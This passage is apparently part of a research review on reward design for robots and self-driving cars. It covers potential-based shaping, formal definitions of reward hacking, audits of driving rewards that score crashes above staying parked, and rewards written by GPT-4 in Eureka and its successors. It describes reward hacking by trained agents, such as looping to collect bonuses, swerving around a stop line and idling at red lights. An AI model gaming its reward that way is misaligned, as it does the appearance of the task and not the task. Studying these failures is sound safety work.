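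By this standard the distance potential is a poor guess. It gives the starting state a value of −4, when the true value is 9.7. Suppose the robot can also fall over, which ends the episode and gives no reward. The terminal potential is zero, as the theorem requires, so a fall at the start gets a shaping reward of 0 + 4 = 4, compared with 1.03 for a step towards the goal. Until the robot has reached the goal a few times, falling over looks like the best action. The theorem still holds, because the total return is 4.0 for a fall and 13.7 for reaching the goal, and a robot that explores for long enough will learn this. Adding a suitable constant to the potential everywhere except at the end states would remove the incentive to fall. A real robot has to survive its own training, so this kind of detail could matter as much as the theorem.

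Wiewiora proved the equivalence for values stored in a table, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks. Updating a network's value estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states, and the size of the shaping rewards affects the size of the updates. Bahrpeyma cites *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* for evidence that shifting the potential by a constant measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning.

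The theorem's most important limit for safety is that it preserves any faults in the original reward. In the restaurant example, a potential-based hint would add the same amount to the scores of the fast and cautious policies, so the fast policy, which sometimes hits people, would still score higher.

### Hackable rewards

A designer's written reward is usually a stand-in for something else, so the same question comes up without any shaping: when is it safe to train on one reward while caring about another? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the opposite rankings described earlier into a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the stand-in, which they call the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies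 π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. The definition allows a proxy to be indifferent between two policies when the true reward is not.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above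 the kitchen alone. It would be hard to guess from the numbers whether a proxy is hackable.

These harmless simplifications are no longer possible when the robot can choose its actions with any probability. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

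The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the reward for each state-action pair multiplied by the expected number of visits to that pair, with later visits discounted, and summed over all pairs. Return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts, like height on a flat, tilted roof. If two rewards give roofs that tilt in different directions, some direction leads up on one and down on the other. A policy that can change slightly in every direction can move that way, raising one return while lowering the other. This is impossible only if the roofs tilt in the same direction, in which case both rewards rank all policies the same way.

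Considering only good policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose return is within a small margin of the best, and to policies with only a little randomness.

The exception is a finite set of policies, such as the eight ways to choose which of three rooms to clean. There the robot can only jump between separate points, and there may be no jump that goes in a bad direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set always has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without ranking them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the proof also requires that the visit counts don't all lie on a single line, because on a line two rewards can only agree completely or disagree completely. This correction is minor and doesn't affect the main theorem.

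Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy, so the shaped reward and the original rank all policies identically and are unhackable on any set of policies. For the finite problems in the paper, the reward changes that affect every policy equally have exactly one independent direction per state, and a potential also has one number per state. So once rewards are averaged over the possible next states, adding a potential-based term and multiplying by a positive constant are the only changes that preserve the whole ranking.

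That is a stricter requirement than keeping the best policy. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, the bonus of 0.2 left going straight as the best choice but reversed the ranking of two bad policies. One steps back and forth forever, and the other stands still for 100 steps before going to the goal. Under the original reward, the slow robot gets about 3.6 and the looping one gets 0. With the bonus, the slow robot gets 3.8 and the looping one gets 10.1. A training run that found the best policy would be fine, but one that stopped early might well end up with the loop.

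Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because one misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable even if training would never come across either policy. In their example, a robot solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would undervalue this, but nobody needs to plan for it. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward does not have to lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. Because of the theorem, designers cannot assume in general that a simplified reward is safe to optimise without limit, but they still have to measure the size of the damage case by case.

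*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer would complain about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this definition for one of its guarantees and notes that it is less strict. In the corridor, suppose the base policy sometimes reaches the goal and the bonus correlates with success under it. A bonus of 1 is then hackable because the robot learns to loop endlessly without reaching the goal, but a bonus of 0.2 is not, because the best policy under that proxy also earns the most true reward. The looser definition seems more useful for deciding whether to deploy a finished robot, though it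 is easy to satisfy if the base policy is poor.

### Hints that change during training

The potentials discussed so far are fixed before training starts, but designers often want a hint that changes as the robot learns. An early study, *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, compared no shaping, fixed shaping and shaping derived from the learner's first experiences on a simulated two-legged walking task. More recent methods add a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations, which shrinks as they become familiar, or use the learner's value estimates as the potential. Bahrpeyma presents a framework covering twelve families of such methods and examines which guarantees still hold.

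Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation still works if the potential changes over time, provided that each step uses the right versions. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the shaping reward for that step has to be

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

with the old version for the state the robot leaves and the new version for the state it reaches. The next step then subtracts exactly what this one added. In the corridor, suppose the designer doubles the potential after the first step, from minus the distance to minus twice the distance. With the correct pairing, every route still gains 4.0 in total. If the program instead computes the first step entirely with the old potential and later steps entirely with the new one, a robot that moved closer on its first step gains about 7.0 from shaping, and one that stood still gains about 8.0. The mistake rewards the robot for being far from its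 goal when the hint changes.

Algorithms that reuse stored records run into this problem more easily. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the shaping reward in a stored record. If the program updates the potential of the state the robot reached but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each version of the problem has the right best policy, but the learner faces a slightly different problem after every update. The theory doesn't establish whether it will still learn well, and Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares the options.

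Curiosity bonuses are harder because they don't naturally have the potential-based form. Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary bonuses into it, with mixed results. One well-known method from 2015 learned a potential from the designer's advice. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method could change the optimal policy. Their replacement phases out the advice by the end of training. The 2025 paper's method instead adjusts the reward during training whenever the learner's estimates indicate that the bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one. Bahrpeyma reports that this kept the benefit of curiosity in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than using no bonus. But the adjustment relies on the learner's estimates of which actions are good, and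 these can be badly wrong early in training.

Bahrpeyma distinguishes between preserving the intended optimum, keeping training stable while the reward moves, and keeping the source of the hints accurate in the new situations that the policy reaches. A potential-based form takes care only of the optimum. Bahrpeyma therefore recommends that researchers test a changing hint in several ways:

- Give the learner hints that are deliberately wrong, and see how much damage they do. A robot that recovers from bad advice in simulation is a better candidate for advice of unknown quality.
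- Search for loops that earn a profit. The circling bicycle would have failed this test.
- Check whether shaping reward leaks out at the end of an episode, as it did when the corridor's goal had a potential of −20.
- Try the finished policy on states and routes that training did not include.
- Track the shaped return and the task reward separately throughout training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task reward falls, the robot is probably collecting hints instead of doing its job.
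- Repeat the training with the hint frozen, to see whether changing it made any difference.

When a program writes the reward, Bahrpeyma also recommends automated checks of the code and a search for counterexamples before deployment. All of these recommendations come from a review of the theory, and Bahrpeyma did not test them on a robot. Some are much easier to carry out in a simulator, where a policy can circle for a million steps without physical wear.

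## What studies of hand-written rewards have found

Researchers usually write a robot's reward as a weighted sum of terms, one for each behavior they want to encourage or discourage. *FT-WBC* (2026) gives a complete example for a four-legged robot with an arm that must keep working after a leg motor weakens or fails. In the first stage of training, the robot only learns to walk, and its reward has 17 terms.

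| What the term measures | Weight | What it is there to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the commanded speed | 1.0 | Ignoring the operator |
| Match with the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | Drifting off course |
| Vertical speed of the body | −0.02 | Bouncing |
| Rolling and pitching speed of the body | −0.001 | Rocking |
| Joint torque | −0.0001 | Straining the motors |
| Joint speed | −0.0001 | Flailing legs |
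| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Jerky movement |
| Change in command since the last step | −0.01 | Abrupt commands |
| Power used by the legs | −0.00004 | Wasting energy |
| Jerkiness of the target joint positions | −0.1 | Trembling |
| Distance of the feet from planned footholds | −10 | Unstable steps |
| Height error of the swinging feet | −30 | Dragging or tripping |
| Foot force above a threshold | 4.0 | Stamping |
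| Movement of feet that are on the ground | 4.0 | Unsteady support |
| Collisions of body parts | −5 | Hitting things |
| Error in body tilt | −5 | Losing balance |
| Horizontal slipping of feet on the ground | −0.04 | Skidding |

Most terms are squared measurements in different units, so the weights alone don't show which terms matter most. A swinging foot that is 5 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 30 × 0.05² = 0.075 points per step. A body part that hits something reduces it by 5 points, and following the commanded speed exactly adds 1 point.

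Only the first two terms describe the task. An owner might also care about collisions and energy use for their own sake, but most of the other terms specify how the robot should walk. The second stage of training adds six terms for the arm and the robot's posture and two for damaged legs, bringing the total to 25. It also cuts the weight on speed to 0.7 and doubles the penalty for tilting, because the robot now has to balance walking against reaching.

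The table of rewards lists movement of a supporting foot in two separate terms. Two penalty terms also have plus signs, so as written they reward the robot for stamping and for moving its feet while they carry weight. The code presumably has the minus signs elsewhere, because the robot works. A long and untidy reward can evidently produce a capable robot. With a partly weakened hip joint, the robot placed an object on a 50-centimetre table in 19 of 20 real attempts. With a locked joint, a fault not included in its training, and a 90-centimetre table, it stayed upright in 14 of 20 attempts and completed the task in 9.

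Rewards of this length are common. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward with 16 terms for a small humanoid, and *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses one with 23 for legged robots of many shapes. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) started with a baseline controller, then added a penalty for moving the joints while standing and trained it further so that the robots would stand better in reality. Rewards can be much shorter when a robot imitates recorded movements, because the recording already defines the style of movement. The reward in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has five terms for matching the recording, two penalties and a bonus for staying up.

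### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined whether rewards like these describe the task their designers intended. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of the papers, they tried to establish every detail of the reward, mostly by writing to the researchers.

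Thirteen of the 19 rewards contained hints about how to drive, such as bonuses for overtaking and penalties for leaving the middle of the lane. Such hints can be wrong, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the ten papers examined in detail, eight used rewards with hints. None of the eight stated the true objective separately from the hints or discussed any guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping. Only one discussed the harm hints can do, reporting that its race car failed to take the best line because the reward function rewarded it for staying in the centre of the track.

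Knox and colleagues then compared an imaginary trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives perfectly for half the route and then crashes. Almost anybody would choose the parked car. The researchers could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. The car could make up that loss by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway scored 501 points, and one that stayed parked scored 0.

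A completed trip scored 1,003 points, so a trained car that could drive well would still do so rather than crash on purpose. The fault matters when the car can't drive well, perhaps because of fog or an unfamiliar city, since these rewards favour setting off even when a person might decide to stay at home.

### Turning a penalty into an accident rate

Two rewards did give the parked car a higher score than the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*, the crash rate above which staying parked scores better than driving.

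The tray robot's earlier reward, 1 point for a delivery and −10 for touching somebody, can serve as an example. Waiting at the kitchen door scores 0. Let p be the fraction of trips that succeed, and suppose that all the others end with a collision. Without discounting, the average score for setting off is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10)

Setting this equal to the 0 points for waiting gives p = 10/11, or about 0.91, so the robot breaks even at ten deliveries per collision. If a delivery covers 15 metres and collisions happen halfway, the robot travels 10 × 15 + 7.5 = 157.5 metres per collision. Even a penalty ten times the reward therefore gives a robot that hits somebody about every 160 metres the same score as one that waits in the kitchen.

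One of the two driving rewards, from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections, gave 1 point for success and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Crossing in four seconds scored 0.8, crashing halfway scored −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scored −1. Trying to cross therefore scored the same on average as waiting if the success rate was 0.835 (= (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1)), or about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing was about 20 metres long, so this break-even rate was about one crash every 110 metres. For the other reward, the strictest of the nine, it was one crash per kilometre.

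For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being drunk. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed at 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk teenagers would count as acceptable. The human figure is rough, and police reports miss many minor collisions, but these errors are too small to explain a 2,000-fold difference. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

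All eight research teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error, the usual cycle of training the car, watching it drive and editing the reward. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects under others. They approve of trial and error in two cases: when the designer is tuning hints that are separate from the true reward, and when watching the car reveals that the designer had misunderstood the task.

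### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues turned their findings into eight checks that a designer can make, most of them without training anything.

| Check | What to ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term prescribe a method, with no guarantee that it is harmless? | A penalty for changing lanes |
| Order of preference | Do people and the reward rank two attempts differently? | Crashing scores above staying parked |
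| Accepted risk | At what accident rate does doing nothing become the better choice? | One crash per 110 metres |
| Loopholes | Does the trained robot do something unwanted that earns reward? | Driving in circles to collect progress |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | No term for passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
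| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward to make learning go better? | All eight teams that replied |
| Incomplete description | Does a publication omit the reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions? | Nine of the ten papers examined in detail |

Failing one of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, and failing one of the others is a warning. The four-legged robot's reward would get several warnings because it counts foot movement twice, the plus and minus signs in its printed formula are confusing, and its collision term gives the same penalty for hitting a table as for hitting a child.

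*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), whose authors include Knox, proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's stated preferences. The paper warns that the measure can mislead designers if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

### The objection to heavy penalties

Practitioners say that correcting the crash-prone rewards with a much larger collision penalty can teach a robot never to move. Suppose the restaurant's owner accepts one collision per 10,000 deliveries, so the designer raises the tray robot's penalty from 10 to 10,000. An early policy that collides with someone on half its trips then averages about −5,000 points per trip, while waiting at the door still scores 0. The robot learns to wait and gets no practice making deliveries.

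The robot that wouldn't touch its button is an example of this. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a penalty scheme that made a car stop too early. When the researchers lowered the scheme's thresholds, the car could avoid the penalty altogether and learned to break traffic rules. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give 100 points for a complete route and subtract only 1 for a collision, which also ends the trip. They explain that the penalty has to be small so that, early in training, it doesn't discourage the car from starting to drive.

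Knox and colleagues argue that difficulty in learning shouldn't determine how many crashes are acceptable. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the designer can set the true crash penalty first, then start training with a lower one to help the car learn, and raise it to the true value as the car improves. By the end of training, the reward ranks policies as intended.

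The tray robot example shows how gradually the penalty would have to increase. Setting off earns more than waiting only while the penalty is smaller than the number of deliveries per collision. That limit is 1 if the robot collides on every second trip and 99 if it collides on one trip in 100. With a penalty of 10,000, setting off is worthwhile only if the robot already collides on no more than about one trip in 10,000, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of trips.

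Penalties that increase during training are already common for legged robots. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises all of its penalties linearly from zero, and reports that this makes the exact weights less critical. Seo and colleagues do something similar for humanoids. So the technique works, but these designers choose the final weights to get a good gait. Knox and colleagues list learning from a reward with a realistic accident rate as future work. Another possibility is to replace the penalty with a separate constraint on collisions.

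### Judging one step at a time

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people write rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to write their most recent reward. The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to train a program in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. They count all 30 as experts, though passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were undergraduates.

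The grid has 4 × 4 cells, or 6 × 6 for the first 12 participants. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the program can move, eat or drink. The program is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

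A reward for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise specifies the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added hints. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, the best policy under 25 of the 30 final rewards did the task as well as possible. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 14, and the other 16 (53%) specified a different task.

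Most of them had made the same mistake of ranking the four situations from worst to best and assigning numbers to match, an approach that 83% of the participants described in some form. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. Although each number looks reasonable, the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the program receives 0.3 points for every step it is hungry but not thirsty.

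If the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the small grid, a program that sets out for the food has a 39% chance of getting there before it is thirsty again. It then has to walk back, losing a point per step. By a rough calculation, going back and forth averages slightly less than 0 points per step, while staying at the water averages almost 0.2. How long the program can remain in a situation therefore matters as much as how good the situation is. Only 30% of the participants made a similar point.

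Rewards written by professionals can also teach unintended behavior. Jaeger and colleagues studied the reward function of Roach, a widely used driving program. It rewards the car at every step for driving at the right speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car receives the full reward. In the CARLA simulator, lights stay red for long periods and green for short ones. Some of the trained cars learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Most training runs eventually overcame this, but even at the end of training the cars slowed down as they approached green lights.

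### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A designer who keeps adjusting a reward by trial and error until training succeeds may also end up with one that works only for the algorithm and settings used in training. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data.

They tested 5,196 rewards in the grid world with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked them by how well the program did the real task during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate and between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, γ. One reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger with γ = 0.8 and about 12,600 with γ = 0.99. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms,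 the values ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

The discount factors tested were 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, which correspond to effective horizons of 100, 5 and 2 steps. Few designers would expect one reward to suit all three, so these results are less surprising than they look. The learning rate is a fairer test because it doesn't affect which policy is best, and in that test the two rankings were almost unrelated.

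Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test was lenient because it was enough for any discarded reward to beat the final one by four steps without hunger per 200-step episode, with any of the three algorithms. Some differences were much larger. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm for a reward that scored 1,031.

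Jaeger and colleagues found the same effect in a realistic driving simulator. They compared Roach's detailed reward with a simple one of their own, which gives points for progress along the route. It gives fewer points while the car is breaking a minor rule and ends the trip if the car breaks a major one. They varied the batch size, which is the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses for each update. The scores are out of 100.

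| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, mainly progress | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batches, cars trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, where they earned points for being in the right place and facing the right way. Cars trained on the simple reward kept improving with scale and reached a score of 64 after 300 million steps. A team that used only the smaller batches would have concluded that driving needs detailed hints in the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

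### How far this applies to current robots

Knox and colleagues reviewed research papers from 2017 to 2020, and none of the cars in them was a commercial product. Reward shaping is still common in research on autonomous driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists reward terms for heading, steering smoothness and the gap to the car in front. It also mentions a bonus for every step without a collision, which a car would also earn while parked.

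Newer driving rewards are often simpler, but they do little better at discouraging risky driving. Under the CaRL reward, a car that crashes halfway along its route scores 50 − 1 = 49 points, while one that stays parked scores 0. The reward closely follows the benchmark's own score, which multiplies progress by a factor for each infraction and so also ranks the crash above staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. Cars may continue after a crash, so one that hits something and still arrives scores 0.25, more than it would get for staying parked.

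In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. They randomized the penalties during training to produce both careful and reckless drivers, and tested with the strictest values. Even with those values, a car loses 2 points for hitting another car at 36 km/h and earns 2 for a route with eight waypoints. Without the small reward terms, a car would break even with two crashes for every successful trip.

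Such a figure is a poor predictor of how the trained car will drive. Sisask and colleagues based their reward on that of an earlier system, Gigaflow, which drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. A lenient reward still favours fewer crashes, and with enough training a car can become far safer than its reward requires. However, Gigaflow achieved that record in traffic made up of copies of its own policy. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy among copies of itself with a simple reward and tested it in difficult traffic. It scored 59.5 out of 100 among its copies, 46.7 among cars that followed a standard rule-based model and 38.8 among replays of recorded human driving. The last test is artificially hard because the replayed cars can't react to the policy, but the policy also scored lower among the rule-based cars,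 which do react, than among its copies.

Sisask and colleagues noticed faults in their reward only after training, when they tested the cars on someone else's benchmark and went through the failures by hand. They watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference between their definition of running a light and the benchmark's. In the other 16%, the car avoided a penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, which covered only the car's own lane. They also watched 117 stop-sign violations, of which 14% were dangerous. The reward had no term for stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from the much more common yield signs.

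The findings about hints and repeated adjustment clearly apply to legged robots. Comparing a whole trip with staying parked is less useful because the four-legged robot makes 50 decisions a second with γ = 0.99, which gives it an effective horizon of only two seconds. Penalties for serious events can still be surprisingly weak. The miniature humanoid loses 10 points for a fall but can earn 3 points per step for following commands, so fewer than four good steps make up for the penalty. The main deterrent is that a fall ends the episode, so the robot earns no further reward. *Shape Your Body* replaces most negative totals with zero, which removes the incentive to fall over to stop losing points. However, when a robot is already doing badly, hitting itself then doesn't reduce its reward any further.

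The 53% from the grid world can't be applied to professional teams, who spend much longer than an hour on a reward and test it on hardware. But they also have a harder job than the participants, because they must choose 25 weights instead of four numbers. Booth and colleagues could identify every faulty reward because a computer can calculate the best policy for such a small grid. Nobody can do this for a walking robot, so its designers see only the policies that their training runs find.

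## Whether software can write or infer the reward instead

Much of the work of writing and editing rewards is routine, and since 2023 researchers have been using language models that can write code to do it. In an older approach, a person still writes the reward, but the robot treats it as evidence of what the designer wants and allows that the designer may have forgotten something.

### One round of Eureka

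In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, but no reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trained a policy in simulation with each one, scored the policies with the benchmark's task metric, and kept the best reward function. It then gave GPT-4 a record of how each term of that function and the task score had changed during training, and asked for 16 revised versions. Each run had five such rounds.

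One of the published rounds concerns a simulated five-fingered hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first reward had a single term, exp(−20d), where d measures how far the object is from the target. The policy reached a task score of 9.29. GPT-4 judged the term mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) if the speed is above 5, otherwise 0

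The task score rose to 10.43, so Eureka kept the revision. But the minus sign in the formula makes the penalty shrink as the speed grows. Just above a speed of 5 it is almost 1 point, at 5.5 it is 0.007 and at 6 it is 0.00005, so a hand that spins the object very fast is barely penalized. GPT-4 described the term as a penalty for large speeds, and no step in the loop checked that description against the formula. Another reward printed in the paper has the same fault.

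On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat the benchmark rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52%. Eureka had an advantage because it could try up to 400 rewards per task (five runs of 80) and choose among them using the same metric as the final comparison. The human-written rewards also had an advantage, because Ma and colleagues kept training settings that suited them. Eureka's performance depended partly on feedback about the separate terms of each reward. When GPT-4 received only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

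Eureka could also start from a reward written by a person. On a two-handed task with a kettle, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a formula. That fits the grid-world study, where most participants ranked the situations sensibly but still specified the wrong task.

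All of this depends on an existing task metric, which may not capture what people want. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting policy ran slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one Eureka had produced by maximising the metric.

### DrEureka and the real robot

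A reward may work well in a simulator because of the simulator's errors. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second. With Eureka's original method, the simulated robot ran fast but dragged three feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell face-first at the starting line.

The researchers then added a safety instruction to GPT-4's prompt, asking for smooth leg movements that stayed away from the joint limits and for a level body at a height of 0.34 metres.

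| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

A search that compared these two rewards by simulated speed would have picked the one that failed.

GPT-4 turned the instruction into a reward that multiplies five factors, each between 0 and 1. If the body is 20 centimetres too low, the reward falls to about 37% of what it would otherwise be, no matter how fast the robot runs. Eureka's earlier reward added its terms, so extra speed could make up for an awkward posture. GPT-4's design is sensible, but a roboticist had supplied the knowledge behind it. For another task, the prompt even included a suggested weight of about 0.00001 for motor torque.

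DrEureka also automates the choice of ranges for domain randomisation. It changes one physical property of the simulator at a time and records the range over which the trained policy still works. GPT-4 then picks a narrower range within those limits, such as friction between 0.5 and 5 instead of between 0 and 10. Ma and colleagues trained 16 policies from 16 such sets of ranges, and these averaged 1.66 metres per second on the real robot, compared with 1.32 for an existing human design. When GPT-4 had to choose ranges without the measured limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors.

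Each of the 16 policies had trained under different conditions, so the researchers could not reliably tell from simulation which was best and ran all of them on the robot. That is reasonable for a small robot on a five-metre laboratory track, but it would be a poor way to choose a policy for a robot that works among people. Performance also varied around the average. In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube, and DrEureka's best policy turned it almost three times as far as the human design did. But the human design never dropped the cube, while DrEureka's policies held it for an average of only 16 seconds.

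DrEureka's most striking success was a robot that balanced on a yoga ball. The simulator modelled the ball as a rigid solid, but the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that the real one was hollow and bouncy. The robot stayed on the real ball for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory and for more than four minutes outdoors. So automated design can produce policies that work despite a large modelling error, at least when somebody knows about the error and describes it.

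### Fourteen methods on one benchmark

Many variations on Eureka followed. REvolve keeps a population of rewards, combines the better ones, and is designed to have people choose between videos of the results. CARD avoids some training runs by first checking whether a new reward scores recorded successes above recorded failures. RDA replaces the task metric with a *vision-language model*, a network that takes pictures and text as input, and uses it to rate how well the robot did each part of the task from images.

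Each team tested its method with its own code, language model and tasks, so their results were hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces the BIRD benchmark, which implements 14 published methods in a single program. The researchers compared six of them (Eureka, REvolve, CARD, RDA, RF-Agent and R*) on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Each method except CARD tried eight rewards in each of five rounds and so trained 40 policies. CARD used about a tenth as much training.

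REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth, which involves humanoids. No other method consistently beat the rest. Eureka, the oldest of the six methods, performed about as well as most of its successors.

The researchers also took 30 individual design choices, from both the literature and their own ideas, and switched each one on in several methods. Only four clearly helped:

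- Keep the policy from the point in training where its own reward was highest, instead of the final one.
- Give the language model a summary of the results.
- Use success at the task to compare the candidates.
- Let the language model see the last four turns of its work.

Most of the others had small or inconclusive effects, including tips on reward engineering in the prompt and a larger population of surviving rewards. The researchers then tried 24 combinations of simple choices on top of RDA. The best combination and a version of it that uses the benchmark's own signal took the top two places in the overall ranking. A small search over procedures thus improved results more than several years of additions had, although the researchers did not test whether this depends on the language model.

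Some of the 24 combinations included an automatic check that a reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Evidently the language model rarely made mistakes that crude, but passing such a test is weak evidence that a reward will work well. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight rewards passed the program's basic checks, yet the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

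The language model's rewards could also produce better policies without getting closer to the benchmark's own reward. The BIRD paper measured the distance between the model's rewards and the benchmark's with a method that ignores potential-based shaping. On the robot-arm tasks, this distance rose slightly over five rounds and had almost no correlation with the score across tasks (−0.08). Many different rewards can lead to a good score, so a high score is weak evidence that the software has inferred what the designer wanted.

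### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers checked whether good scores meant good behaviour by watching 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows the correlation between the completion ratings and the benchmark scores, which is 1 if both put the clips in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

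| Simulated tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
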